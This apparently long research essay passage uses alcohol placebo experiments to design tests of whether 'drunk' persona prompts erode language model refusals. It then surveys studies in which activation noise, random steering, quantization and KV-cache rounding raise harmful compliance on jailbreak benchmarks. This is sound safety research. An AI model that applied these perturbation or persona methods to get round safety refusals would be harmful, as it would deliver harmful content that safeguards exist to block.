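In the invented example, sober people make 2 more remarks when they believe they have drunk alcohol. If only 45% believed it, the observed difference would be 0.9, with a standard error of about 1.3. The experimenter would probably report that belief has no effect, even though the experiment had failed to convince most people.

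People can also believe what they are told to different degrees. In *The Influence of Alcohol on Rumination and Metacognitions in Major Depressive Disorder*, 20 of 22 people in the placebo group believed that they had drunk alcohol. But at the end, the placebo group estimated their blood alcohol at 0.04% on average, compared with 0.07% in the alcohol group. Because the groups' beliefs differed even though both had been told the same thing, belief could account for part of any difference between them.

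Bègue and colleagues dropped six men who suspected that their drink wasn't what they had been told. The rumination study instead moved its two sceptics into the control group. Both choices undo some of the random assignment. People who see through a placebo may be more experienced drinkers or more attentive, so removing them leaves a placebo group that differs from the others in more than its beliefs. Moving them also changes the baseline group. It is safer to analyse everyone in the group they started in, and then separately report the results without the sceptics.

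### Believing you have drunk and believing what drink does

An instruction such as "this is vodka" changes what someone believes they have drunk. Alcohol researchers call that belief the dosage set. Expectancy, in the strict sense, is what a person believes alcohol does to people, which they have usually learned long before the experiment. Many papers use "expectancy" for both beliefs. Bègue and colleagues, for instance, refer to three "expectancy levels", but they varied how much alcohol the men thought they had drunk.

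The told factor changes only the dosage set, and its effect depends on the person's existing expectancy about what alcohol does. Someone who is convinced they have drunk three vodkas, but thinks vodka makes people sleepy, has no particular reason to become rude. So even when everyone believes the instruction, the told effect may be zero because nobody associates alcohol with the behaviour being studied.

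One way to check is to ask people some time before the experiment what they think alcohol does, then see whether being told they are drinking it has a larger effect on those who expect rudeness. This comparison needs care because the beliefs aren't randomly assigned, and people who think alcohol makes everyone aggressive may be more aggressive themselves.

The distinction also applies to persona prompts. Telling a model that it is drunk creates something like a dosage set. If the prompt doesn't describe how drunk people behave, the model has to rely on what it learned about that in training.

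### When people can feel the alcohol

The anti-placebo group is the weakest part of the design, because people can feel the effects of alcohol. In *The balanced placebo design*, Lyvers and Maltzman (1991) assigned 80 people to the four groups and gave half of them enough vodka to reach a peak blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in much of Europe. The anti-placebo group's ratings of how much alcohol their drinks contained reflected what they had drunk rather than what they had been told. Lyvers and Maltzman concluded that the design can't separate the effects of alcohol from those of the instruction at doses large enough to affect behaviour.

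People in the anti-placebo group who notice the alcohol can severely distort the results. Suppose they behave just like those who knew about it from the start, making 9 remarks each instead of 5. The invented example then changes as follows.

| Share of anti-placebo group that notices | Anti-placebo average | Told effect | Given effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
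| Half | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 9 | 1 | 4 | −2 |

The ethanol and the instruction have equally strong effects in every row. But as more people in the anti-placebo group notice the alcohol, the estimated effect of ethanol grows, the estimated effect of belief shrinks, and the interaction changes sign. A failed anti-placebo group therefore biases the results toward the impairment explanation.

The deception seems to fail often. According to Bègue and colleagues, suspicion reached 60% or even 90% in some earlier balanced placebo studies. In their own experiment, only two men in the anti-placebo groups were suspicious, which is surprising because some of them had drunk about 60 ml of pure alcohol. The cover story may have been convincing, or some of the men may have just repeated what the hostess had told them, since they answered two to six hours after drinking.

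Researchers can keep the dose of alcohol low enough that participants don't notice it. But a dose too small to feel may also be too small to impair anyone, so if researchers find that the alcohol itself has no effect, they learn little about people who are drunk.

Another approach is to let people feel the effects of alcohol and give them a false explanation. *Improving credibility of instructions in the balanced placebo design* tested this on 42 people with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.055%. Researchers told all of them that they had received no alcohol. They told some that a second drug, actually a placebo, would make them feel drunk, and others that a display of briefly flashed images would. A third group got no explanation. The people given the drug explanation reported feeling less intoxicated than the other groups, but no less physically impaired. They also doubted the experimenter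 less often than the people given no explanation, and took longer to start doubting.

This makes the deception more convincing, but someone who thinks a strange drug has made them dizzy may feel as free to misbehave as someone who blames vodka. To keep the comparison fair, an experimenter would have to tell all four groups about the sham drug.

The anti-placebo group is also the hardest to justify ethically. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out that the design deceives people in two of its four groups, and those in the anti-placebo group take a drug without knowing it. Bègue and colleagues got a kind of indirect consent by reading each man a list of 30 ingredients that included alcohol over the phone and excluding anyone who objected to alcohol. They also kept the men on site until the alcohol had worn off.

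### Placebo drinkers who try harder

Even a perfectly convincing placebo may not produce drunken behaviour. *Understanding alcohol expectancy effects* (Testa and colleagues, 2006) summarises a 2005 symposium at which Maria Testa and Antonia Abbey suggested that people who think they have drunk alcohol may compensate by paying closer attention to what is going on around them, which they can do because they are sober. John Curtin presented research in which this kind of compensation appeared to improve performance.

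Compensation would distort an ordinary placebo trial. If extra care reduced the placebo group's rude remarks from 6 to 3 in the invented example, the trial would compare 9 with 3 and find a difference of 6. But drunk people who know they are drunk make only 5 more rude remarks than sober people who know they are sober. A control group would reveal the problem, because the placebo group would score below it.

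A control group is less helpful when compensation and permission cancel out. If believing they drank alcohol gives people an excuse that adds two rude remarks, and extra care removes two, the placebo and control groups have the same average. The told effect in sober people then appears to be zero, even though the belief changed their behaviour in two ways. An experimenter might be able to separate these effects by adding a task on which care helps and an excuse does not, such as spotting errors in a text. If the placebo group did better than the control group on that task, equal rudeness would no longer be good evidence that the belief had no effect.

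## What did the alcohol studies find?

The idea that drunkenness works as an excuse comes more from anthropology than from laboratory experiments. In *Drunken Comportment* (1969), the Californian social scientists MacAndrew and Edgerton attacked what they called the conventional wisdom about drink, which TIME's *The Rules of Drunkenness* summed up as the belief that alcohol anaesthetises the higher centres of the brain and lets the beast out. They accepted that alcohol makes people clumsy everywhere, but not that it makes them behave badly everywhere.

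### Drunkenness as time out

One of their cases was the Camba of eastern Bolivia, whom the anthropologist Dwight Heath studied in the 1950s. The Camba drank almost pure alcohol at parties that could last a whole weekend, often until they passed out. Heath reported no fighting or sexual licence. Another case was the Papago of Arizona, who got drunk peacefully on cactus wine at a yearly ceremony but often became violent when they drank whiskey.

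MacAndrew and Edgerton argued that even where drunk people do behave worse, they still observe a "within-limits clause", breaking some rules but not the most serious ones. If alcohol simply switched off self-control, we would expect them to break those too. MacAndrew and Edgerton proposed instead that many societies treat drunkenness as "time out", a period in which people are less answerable for what they do. Drinkers learn how much the time out excuses and stay within that limit.

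This evidence has weaknesses. Most of it comes from ethnographers who were studying something else, and in 1984 the sociologist Robin Room argued that ethnographers tend to play down the harm that drinking does. Societies also differ in what people drink, how fast they drink it, and who is watching. The Camba show that alcohol isn't enough to cause violence, but it could still contribute by weakening people's control over whatever impulses their society gives them. A blog post, *Drunken Comportment review* (2012), adds that customers in the same bar behave very differently when drunk, and that the theory explains little about people who drink alone. A defender of the theory could reply that people don't have to use the permission they're given, but then something else has to explain who does.

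### Shocks in the laboratory

Lang, Goeckner, Adesso and Marlatt tested the idea in a 1975 experiment with 96 men who were heavy social drinkers, using the four groups of the balanced placebo design. An accomplice insulted half of the men. Each man then played a teacher and chose the strength and length of the electric shock to give the accomplice for each mistake. Men who believed they had drunk vodka gave stronger and longer shocks, and whether they had actually drunk it made no significant difference.

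That striking result did not hold up well when Bushman and Cooper pooled it with five other balanced placebo experiments on male heavy drinkers. They measured the effect size *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Across the six experiments, sober men who thought they had drunk alcohol were, if anything, less aggressive than sober men who knew they hadn't (*d* = −0.33, 95% interval −0.48 to 0.05). The interval should be centred on the average but isn't, so there may be a misprint, but neither the average nor the interval suggests that believing they have drunk alcohol makes heavy drinkers more aggressive.

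Hull and Bond had come to a similar view in a 1986 meta-analysis of 34 balanced placebo studies, only five of which measured aggression. Bushman and Cooper report that Hull and Bond concluded from those five that alcohol increased aggression but that believing one had drunk alcohol did not.

Bushman and Cooper's main analysis covers 30 experiments in which male social drinkers could attack another man, usually with shocks. The table gives the average effect sizes, with 95% intervals, for all 30 and for two subsets. A positive figure means the first group was more aggressive.

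| Comparison | All 30 studies | Studies with alcohol, placebo and control groups | Balanced placebo studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol against control | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.11 (−0.10 to 0.33) | 0.14 (−0.09 to 0.36) |
| Alcohol against placebo | 0.61 (0.51 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.48) | 0.31 (0.09 to 0.54) |
| Anti-placebo against control | 0.06 (−0.17 to 0.29) | – | 0.06 (−0.17 to 0.29) |
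| Placebo against control | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.29) | −0.10 (−0.31 to 0.12) | −0.13 (−0.35 to 0.10) |

The first column doesn't add up because different studies supply different rows. The gap between the alcohol and control groups should equal the gap between alcohol and placebo plus the gap between placebo and control, but 0.61 + 0.10 is 0.71, and the table has 0.25. Three quarters of the comparisons behind the 0.61 come from studies that lacked a control group or some other part of the full set, and those studies found much larger effects. In the balanced placebo studies, the sum is 0.18 and the measured gap is 0.14, which is close enough.

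That last column is therefore the best one for separating belief from drug. Setting the control group at 0 puts the alcohol group at 0.14, the placebo group at −0.13 and the anti-placebo group at 0.06. The formulas for the four groups then give

given effect = ½[(0.14 + 0.06) − (−0.13 + 0)] ≈ 0.17

told effect = ½[(0.14 − 0.13) − (0.06 + 0)] ≈ −0.03

interaction = (0.14 + 0.13) − (0.06 − 0) = 0.21.

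Judging by the widths of the published intervals, the margin of error is about 0.16 on the first two figures and 0.33 on the third. Alcohol therefore had a small effect, barely distinguishable from chance, and belief had no detectable effect. Bushman and Cooper suggest that alcohol may cause aggression only when people both drink it and know that they have. The interaction estimate of 0.21 is consistent with that, but its margin of error is so wide that the true value could easily be zero.

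### How far to trust those averages

Only four of the 30 studies had an anti-placebo group. In three of them, what people had actually drunk affected what they said they had drunk. The same was true in 10 of the 13 placebo studies that reported a check. Bushman and Cooper conclude that people in both groups generally realized they had been deceived.

It is hard to know which way this biases the results. Anti-placebo drinkers who notice the vodka can make the drug's effect look too large, as in the example of the rude remarks. But Taylor and Leonard, whom Bushman and Cooper quote, argued in 1983 that people who catch the experimenter in a lie become suspicious and watch their own behaviour. That would make the anti-placebo group too gentle and hide an effect of the drug. It would do the same to the placebo group, inflating the gap between alcohol and placebo. Bushman and Cooper therefore prefer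 to compare the alcohol and control groups, which involves no lie but can't separate the effect of belief from that of ethanol.

More worryingly, the results depended on whether the experimenters knew who had drunk alcohol. The alcohol group was more aggressive than the control group by 0.46 when they knew, but the difference was −0.13 (interval −0.38 to 0.12) when they didn't. The gap between alcohol and placebo also fell, from 0.76 to 0.28. Blind studies may also have differed from the others in ways that nobody recorded, but part of alcohol's well-known effect on aggression seems to have come from experimenters treating drunk men differently.

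Later reviews mostly attribute the aggression to alcohol itself. Exum (2006), in *Alcohol and Aggression*, reviewed seven published meta-analyses and concluded that the belief that one has drunk alcohol has a minimal effect. The seven don't independently confirm this, because they draw on overlapping sets of experiments and share the same failed deceptions. A newer meta-analysis, *The Proximal Effects of Acute Alcohol Consumption on Male-to-Female Aggression* (2015), covers 22 studies from 1981 to 2014 and finds that men who drank alcohol were more aggressive towards women, with a *d* of 0.36. This agrees well with older estimates of the effect of drinking, but leaves open how much of that effect is due to belief.

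### Hot sauce in Grenoble

Bègue and colleagues thought the reviews had underestimated the effect of belief because so many of the experiments had failed to deceive anyone. They tried to do better in their own study, which used the invented food-tasting company, had nine groups and ended with 116 men.

Before the drinks came, an accomplice posing as another taster gave each man a look of dislike, swore and left the room. Once the man had finished his cocktails, the accomplice came back, kicked his chair and left him a plate of mashed potato loaded with hot sauce. The man had to season the accomplice's potato in return. He had 50 capsules of Tabasco, 80 of salt, and a chart warning that six or more doses of Tabasco might cause vomiting. A second accomplice urged him to take revenge. He sat behind a screen so that nobody could see what he did, and he believed he wouldn't meet the first accomplice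 again.

The more alcohol the men thought they had drunk, the more sauce and salt they used. The amount they had actually drunk made no detectable difference, and it did not change the effect of belief. Bègue and colleagues had expected both the believed and the actual amount to matter.

The belief effect is evidence against Exum's conclusion, but it is fragile. Its *t* statistic was 1.99, which barely reaches the usual threshold for significance, and the amount of sauce varied so much among the men who used the most that the analysis had to use logarithms. Dropping the two most extreme men made the effect slightly stronger, so it doesn't depend on them.

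The missing drug effect is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the doses were low. The strongest cocktails held about 59 ml (47 grams) of pure alcohol, or 0.63 grams per kilogram for a man of the median weight, 75 kg. According to the review *Intoxicated aggression*, experiments have shown a significant increase in aggression at 0.75 grams per kilogram and above. So most of the Grenoble men who drank the strongest cocktails were below the dose at which we would expect a clear effect. Bègue and colleagues also suggest that some men may already have been sobering up when they seasoned the potato, about 37 minutes after drinking, and that the provocation was so strong that sober men may have wanted revenge just as much.

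Higher doses of alcohol do seem to increase aggression. In *Revisiting the alcohol-aggression link*, 75 light and heavy drinkers had four drinks, either alcohol or placebo, and played a competitive shock game after each one. Aggression rose with breath alcohol level. However, it is presumably harder to believe that a fourth placebo contains alcohol than a first, so the groups may have increasingly differed in what they believed they were drinking.

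### False memories from plain tonic

Assefi and Garry (2003), in *ABSOLUT® Memory Distortions*, gave students in New Zealand plain tonic in a room set up as a bar, and told half of them it was vodka and tonic. Everyone then watched slides of a man shoplifting in a bookshop. Later they read a description of the theft that was wrong about four details, such as the colour of a candle, and neutral about four others. In the final test they chose between what they had seen and a false alternative.

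Assefi and Garry analysed 117 of the 148 students, having lost most of the others to an equipment failure. Students who thought they had drunk vodka were more likely to pick the false detail when the description had suggested it, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The two groups did equally well on the neutral details, so believing they had drunk vodka made students more willing to go along with what somebody else had told them but did not stop them from watching the slides.

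The students in the vodka group were also more confident, by about 0.6 standard deviations, whether or not they were right. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that they were acting like drunk people with bad memories. Someone acting forgetful should do worse on all the questions and sound less sure. The main result is a single finding with a *p*-value of 0.04, though, and a replication would make it more convincing.

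### Does alcohol release the brake?

Pharmacological disinhibition, the oldest of the disputed explanations, is the view that alcohol disables whatever part of the brain normally restrains aggression. It explains why aggression rises with dose, and why alcohol increases aggression more than a placebo does even when the experimenters don't know who received which.

The theory that alcohol removes inhibitions has more difficulty explaining why drunk people behave well in some situations. Bushman and Cooper list several examples. In a 1985 experiment by Jeavons and Taylor, drunk men were far more aggressive than men given a placebo (*d* = 0.93), but the difference disappeared when the experimenters introduced a norm of low aggression. In a 1988 study by Taylor and Sears, alcohol had no effect when nobody encouraged the men to give stronger shocks, and an effect of 0.31 when somebody pressed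 them hard. If alcohol had removed the men's inhibitions, they shouldn't have needed encouragement to be aggressive, and a reminder of the rules shouldn't have restrained them. These results are about the closest laboratory equivalent of the within-limits clause.

### Does alcohol narrow attention?

*Alcohol Myopia Revisited* reviews the alcohol myopia model, in which alcohol leaves people able to notice only the most obvious cues around them. An insult is usually more obvious than the reasons for ignoring it, so a drunk person responds to the insult. If the most obvious cue is instead a reason for restraint, alcohol should do no harm and may even help.

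This explains both of Taylor's results, and it also predicts that a distraction can make drunk people less aggressive than sober people. A 2007 experiment by Giancola and Corman, described in ISRA's *Alcohol Causes Aggression. Can It Reduce Aggression Too?*, found just that. Drunk people with a distracting task were the least aggressive group, and drunk people without one were the most aggressive. Gallagher and Parrott replicated this in 2011 and also measured where people's attention was.

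The model also fits the finding that alcohol affects behaviour most when people are torn between acting and holding back. Steele and Southwick (1985), in *Alcohol and social behavior I*, sorted tests of 12 social behaviours by whether the person had a strong reason not to do something they were strongly inclined to do. Drunk people behaved a full standard deviation more extremely than sober people when they faced this conflict, but only 0.1 standard deviations more extremely when they didn't. The difference under conflict grew with the dose, and expectancies did not account for it. Similarly, in the shock experiments, alcohol had an effect of 0.69 relative to placebo when the victim could retaliate and 0.13 when he couldn't. Presumably, fear of retaliation restrained the sober men, while the drunk men overlooked the risk.

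One result in Bushman and Cooper's review fits the myopia explanation less well. When men could tell that their shocks hurt, placebo drinkers became gentler, but drunk men became more aggressive. If a drunk man had failed to notice the pain, he should have carried on as before. Myopia also doesn't explain why people who drink tonic behave as if it were vodka, since tonic doesn't narrow attention.

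### Do people do what they expect drink to do?

Expectancy theories fit those people well. They explain why alcoholics drank more when they thought there was vodka in the glass, and why the men in Grenoble used the sauce. The clearest evidence may be a 1974 study by Alioto, which Bushman and Cooper summarise. Everyone received an inert substance, but those who expected alcohol were the most aggressive and those who expected marijuana were the least. The groups differed only in what they believed they had taken and what they associated with it.

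Such associations may affect people even when they haven't drunk anything. Bègue and colleagues cite work by Bartholow and Heinz in which people recognised aggressive words faster after seeing something related to alcohol and judged a stranger's behaviour as more hostile after seeing alcohol advertisements.

But expectancy theories can't easily explain why the placebo groups in Bushman and Cooper's better-controlled studies were no more aggressive than the control groups. One possible reason is that some participants didn't believe they were drinking alcohol. Another comes from Siegel's theory of drug tolerance. In this theory, the taste and smell of alcohol trigger a learned bodily reaction that opposes the drug. A placebo would trigger the reaction without the drug, leaving the drinker calmer than someone given plain tonic. But the theory also predicts that people who drink alcohol without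 tasting it will be especially aggressive, and the anti-placebo groups weren't.

Quigley and Leonard (2006), in *Alcohol expectancies and intoxicated aggression*, find that people expect drinking to cause aggression, though more in others than in themselves. They think this expectancy can contribute to violence, but only when alcohol has already turned the drinker's attention towards something provoking. The effect of belief would then depend on having drunk, much as Bushman and Cooper suggested. If the Grenoble result is right, this explanation is incomplete, because belief mattered about as much in sober men as in drunk ones in that study.

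### Is the drink an excuse?

The excuse theory is close to expectancy but adds that people misbehave after drinking because they count on others to blame the alcohol. It is the nearest human counterpart of the permission explanation, and it is surprisingly hard to confirm. Quigley and Leonard looked at whether observers hold drunk people less responsible for the harm they cause, and found the evidence inconclusive. The theory could still be true, since drinkers might expect to be excused even if they aren't, but it loses one source of support.

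The experiments with female victims test the excuse theory fairly directly. In six studies that Bushman and Cooper pooled, drunk men and women were both more aggressive towards women than towards men. Bushman and Cooper mention that the excuse theory might explain this, since attacking a woman usually attracts more disapproval and an excuse should therefore be more useful. But the pattern also appeared in people who had drunk alcohol without being told. Compared with sober controls, they were 0.51 more aggressive towards women and 0.30 less aggressive towards men. People who believed they had drunk tonic had no excuse to use, so the excuse theory is wrong about this case unless most of them noticed the alcohol, which is quite possible.

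The Grenoble study raises a different problem for the idea that drink serves as an excuse. The men were behind a screen and would never see their victim again, so they had little need of an excuse, except perhaps to themselves. Later, they told someone they took for the manager that they had used an average of 3.7 doses of Tabasco, when they had used 5.9. If drink works as an excuse, the men who thought they were drunk should have been more honest about the amount than those who thought they were sober. Bègue and colleagues had the data to check this but report only the overall average.

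### Belief for conduct, drug for skill?

Textbooks often attribute changes in social behaviour, especially behaviour people disapprove of, to the belief that one has drunk alcohol, and changes in skill and memory to the alcohol itself. This summary goes back largely to Hull and Bond. According to Assefi and Garry, Hull and Bond found that placebos affect behaviour people normally keep in check, including laughing out loud, but not reaction times, memory for word lists or general knowledge.

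| Outcome | Effect of belief | Effect of alcohol itself |
|---|---|---|
| Amount drunk in a taste test (Marlatt and colleagues) | People drink more | None found |
| Shocks given in balanced placebo studies (Bushman and Cooper) | About zero | Small increase |
| Hot sauce and salt (Bègue and colleagues) | Increase | None found, at modest doses |
| Accepting a false suggestion (Assefi and Garry) | Increase | Not tested |
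| Memory for other details (Assefi and Garry) | None found | Not tested |

The largest exception is aggression, which is among the most disapproved of social behaviors. Hull and Bond themselves attributed it to the drug. *Alcohol and Sexual Assault* likewise finds that alcohol's effects on aggression are mainly pharmacological, while research on sexuality has reached different conclusions. Placebo drinkers report more sexual arousal and more interest in erotic material. So the summary holds for sex and for drinking itself, but mostly fails for violence. Jeanette Norris and colleagues reviewed placebo studies of women for the symposium reported in *Understanding alcohol expectancy effects* and also found that belief had effects in only a few areas.

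Alcohol can also affect social behaviour through perception. *Effects of alcohol consumption and alcohol expectancy* (2009) divided 96 people among the four conditions and asked them to label faces that blended two emotions. Those who drank alcohol tended to see disgusted men as angry. The effect did not appear with women's faces, or with faces between angry and happy, so it may be a quirk of one task. If it is real, a drunk man could start a fight because he misread another man's face, which is a failure of skill.

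Belief sometimes affects skills too. Kvavilashvili and Ellis gave people a dummy pill, told them it would impair their memory, and found that their memory got worse. One reason alcohol placebos don't impair memory for word lists may be that nobody tells the drinkers what to expect. The dose also matters. *Pharmacological and Expectancy Effects of a Low Amount of Alcohol Drinking* aimed for a blood alcohol concentration of only 0.02% and found that belief changed people's risky choices more than the alcohol did. At a high enough dose, the alcohol would presumably have the larger effect.

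A more accurate summary is that people's belief that they have drunk alcohol most clearly affects choices where little discourages them, such as how much to drink or whether to accept a suggestion. Alcohol itself most clearly affects skills, and choices in which a sober person would notice a good reason to stop. This summary fits most of the results above, but it was written after they were known, and nobody has tested it as a prediction.

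### One outcome is not enough

An experimenter who measured only how much people drank would have concluded that belief explains drunken behaviour. One who measured only shocks would probably have credited the drug, and one who used only word lists would have found no effect of belief. An experiment therefore needs several outcomes from the same subjects, including at least one kind of misconduct and one skill that the misconduct doesn't depend on. In Assefi and Garry's test, for example, answers to neutral questions showed that memory was intact, while answers to misleading ones showed that behaviour had changed. For a language model with a drunk persona, this means measuring its ability to recognise harm and its performance on unrelated tasks as well as its harmful compliance.

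## What would count as really perturbing a model?

A disturbance must meet four requirements to be a language model's counterpart to ethanol. It should carry no meaning about roles or harm, which rules out fine-tuning on drunk texts. It should come in graded doses, because the impairment explanation predicts more failures as the disturbance grows. The experimenter should be able to apply it without mentioning it in the prompt, so that the prompt can vary independently. It should also have a measured effect on general ability, which serves as a breath test. Otherwise, a disturbance that doesn't affect refusal might just have been too weak.

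### Noise and random directions

The simplest candidate is random noise. If *h* is the list of *d* activations at some layer, the experimenter changes it to

*h′* = *h* + *ε*,

where each entry of *ε* is a fresh draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The dose is σ.

Another option is to pick one direction at random and steer the model along it:

*h′* = *h* + *c·μ·v*,

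where *v* is the direction, with length 1, and *μ* is the average length of the activations at that layer. The dose is *c*, so *c* = 0.5 means a push half as long as a typical activation.

Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√*d*, so it is the same size as steering of length *cμ* when σ = *cμ*/√*d*. The two can still have different effects, because steering shifts every token in the same direction, while independent noise partly cancels out wherever later layers average over tokens. Averaging over 100 tokens would shrink the noise to a tenth of its size and leave the steering unchanged.

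A random direction is usually almost unrelated to any particular concept, such as refusal. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, with any given direction. At *c* = 0.75, adding a random direction would move the activations along the refusal direction by only about 1% of the length of a typical activation. But some random directions will happen to favour refusal and others compliance, so an experimenter needs to test many of them.

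*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) reports that adding Gaussian noise to models' activations raised harmful output by as much as 27% and left their reasoning largely intact. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) similarly reports that light noise in either the weights or the activations can substantially weaken safety behaviour.

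In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered models in random directions. Without steering, the models refused all 100 harmful requests in *JailbreakBench*. Random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. The first version of the paper gave a range of 2% to 27%.

They also tested 1,000 random directions on all 100 requests, at doses chosen to preserve the models' general abilities. Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. At that dose, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by less than 1%. Their judge counted incoherent replies as safe, and human raters agreed with it on 94 of 100 replies it had marked as harmful, so incoherent replies don't explain the result.

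Steering along a direction with a known meaning is much less suitable, even if the meaning seems unrelated to harm. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. In every model but the smallest, the effect was closely related to how much the trait's direction overlapped with the refusal direction. Yet removing the overlapping part reduced the effect by only 11% to 25% on average, so an experimenter can't make a trait direction neutral just by removing its overlap with refusal.

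Steering a model towards one behaviour normally changes others too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and measured changes in 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, far below the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

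That seems to conflict with the compliance that Korznikov and colleagues found, but the two measurements differ. Ong and colleagues kept doses low enough to avoid degenerate text, used harmless or borderline requests, and averaged the changes over all prompts, so increases and decreases could cancel out.

### Rounding the numbers

Quantization saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. A 4-bit version, for example, rounds each weight to one of 16 values. The rounding errors have no obvious meaning, and anyone can quantize a model without changing the prompt.

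But the errors form one fixed pattern, and that pattern matters. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports on three small models. Rounding Qwen2.5-3B to 4 bits raised the share of harmful replies from 18.0% to 24.2% when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, but rounding Llama-3.2-3B lowered its compliance with jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8%. The third model showed no significant change.

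Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, either by shuffling the real ones or by drawing Gaussian noise. Across six such versions of each model, the average change was +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero. Individual versions of Llama varied from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so someone who tested only one could have reported that noise strengthens refusal or that it weakens it.

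Kaya varied the dose by using the weights *W* + *aE*, where *W* is the original weights, *E* is the real rounding error and *a* is the dose. Compliance changed almost linearly as *a* rose from −1 to 2, and the estimated effect reversed when *a* was negative. This scale measures dose much better than the number of bits does, because methods with the same number of bits can have very different effects. In Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), one common 4-bit format never changed refusal by more than about 3 points, while another 4-bit method changed it by up to 57.

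Kaya's results also limit what we can learn about roles from random noise. A drunk persona might damage a model's computation in a particular pattern, as rounding does, in which case random noise of the same size might have no effect. An experimenter could at least test whether size alone is enough. They would measure how far the persona prompt moves the activations just before the reply begins, then remove the prompt and add a random vector of the same length to the activations at that point. If the model still refused, the persona's effect would have to depend on more than the size of the change.

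### Temperature and neutral text

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If the model gives token *i* a score *zᵢ*, it picks that token with probability

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Raising *T* makes unlikely tokens more likely, but it acts after the model has computed the scores. At the first token, a high temperature can therefore make a model comply without disturbing its computation at all. Later tokens are different, because the model has to continue from whatever odd words it has already produced.

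Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. Even a small, constant chance of complying can produce such mixed results. If a model had a 5% chance of complying with a request on each try, it would comply at least once in 20 tries 64% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones.

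Fine-tuning on neutral text could teach the model to comply, because text that never mentions harm may still consist of examples in which someone asks for something and gets it. As a control, researchers in the same fine-tuning study trained models on text that the models had generated themselves. This slightly improved safety at first and slightly reduced it after more training, but training on new text reduced it far more. What the text teaches therefore seems to matter more than the process of changing the weights.

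The table compares the candidates. An experimenter can apply any of them without mentioning it in the prompt.

| Candidate | Free of meaning? | Graded doses? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in activations | Yes | Yes, σ | May partly cancel out across tokens |
| Steering in a random direction | Almost, over many directions | Yes, *c* | Single directions can mislead |
| Quantization | Probably, but each pattern has its own bias | Only a few steps | The number of bits doesn't predict the effect |
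| Shuffled rounding errors | Yes, over many shuffles | Yes, by scaling | Little average effect at the 4-bit size |
| Temperature | Yes | Yes, *T* | Leaves the computation of scores intact |
| Fine-tuning on neutral text | No | Partly | Teaches the model something |

Random steering and Gaussian noise are the cleanest treatments. Using both would be better, since a result that appears with only one may be an artifact of that method.

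An exam score may be too crude to confirm that a perturbation took effect. In Kaya's experiment, half of the real rounding error made Llama-3.2-3B comply 5.8 points less often but barely changed how well it predicted ordinary text. A more sensitive check is to count how many replies change at all. Rounding Kaya's models to 8 bits didn't make them worse at predicting text or significantly change their compliance, but it changed at least 65% of their replies.

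### Why noise seems to break safety in some studies only

Part of the disagreement may come from how often the models complied before they were disturbed. Suppose a disturbance reverses a tenth of all decisions, whichever way they went. A model that had refused all of 100 harmful requests would now comply with 10. A model that had complied with 45 would now refuse 4.5 of those and comply with 5.5 of the others, for a total of 46. The same disturbance adds 10 harmful responses in the first case and only 1 in the second, so it looks like an attack on safety only in the first.

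Korznikov and colleagues started from 0% compliance, so noise could only raise it, whereas the Llama model in Kaya's study started from 45%, which noise could also lower. But Qwen started from 18%, and random errors didn't raise its average much either, so the starting point can't be the whole explanation.

The dose probably matters too. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four models in random directions:

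*θ′* = *θ* + *α·d̂*,

where *θ* is the original weights, *α* is the dose and *d̂* is a random direction, scaled so that the change in each layer is as large as the layer's own weights when *α* = 1. The models kept refusing harmful requests at small doses, then stopped abruptly as *α* grew. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin. The models' general abilities, by contrast, declined gradually from the start. Kaya's random errors were presumably small enough to stay inside the basin.

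Rounding the values in a model's KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens as the model writes, produces similar curves. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports the share of 320 harmful requests that models refused when these values were rounded to fewer bits.

| Model | Unrounded | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
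| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |

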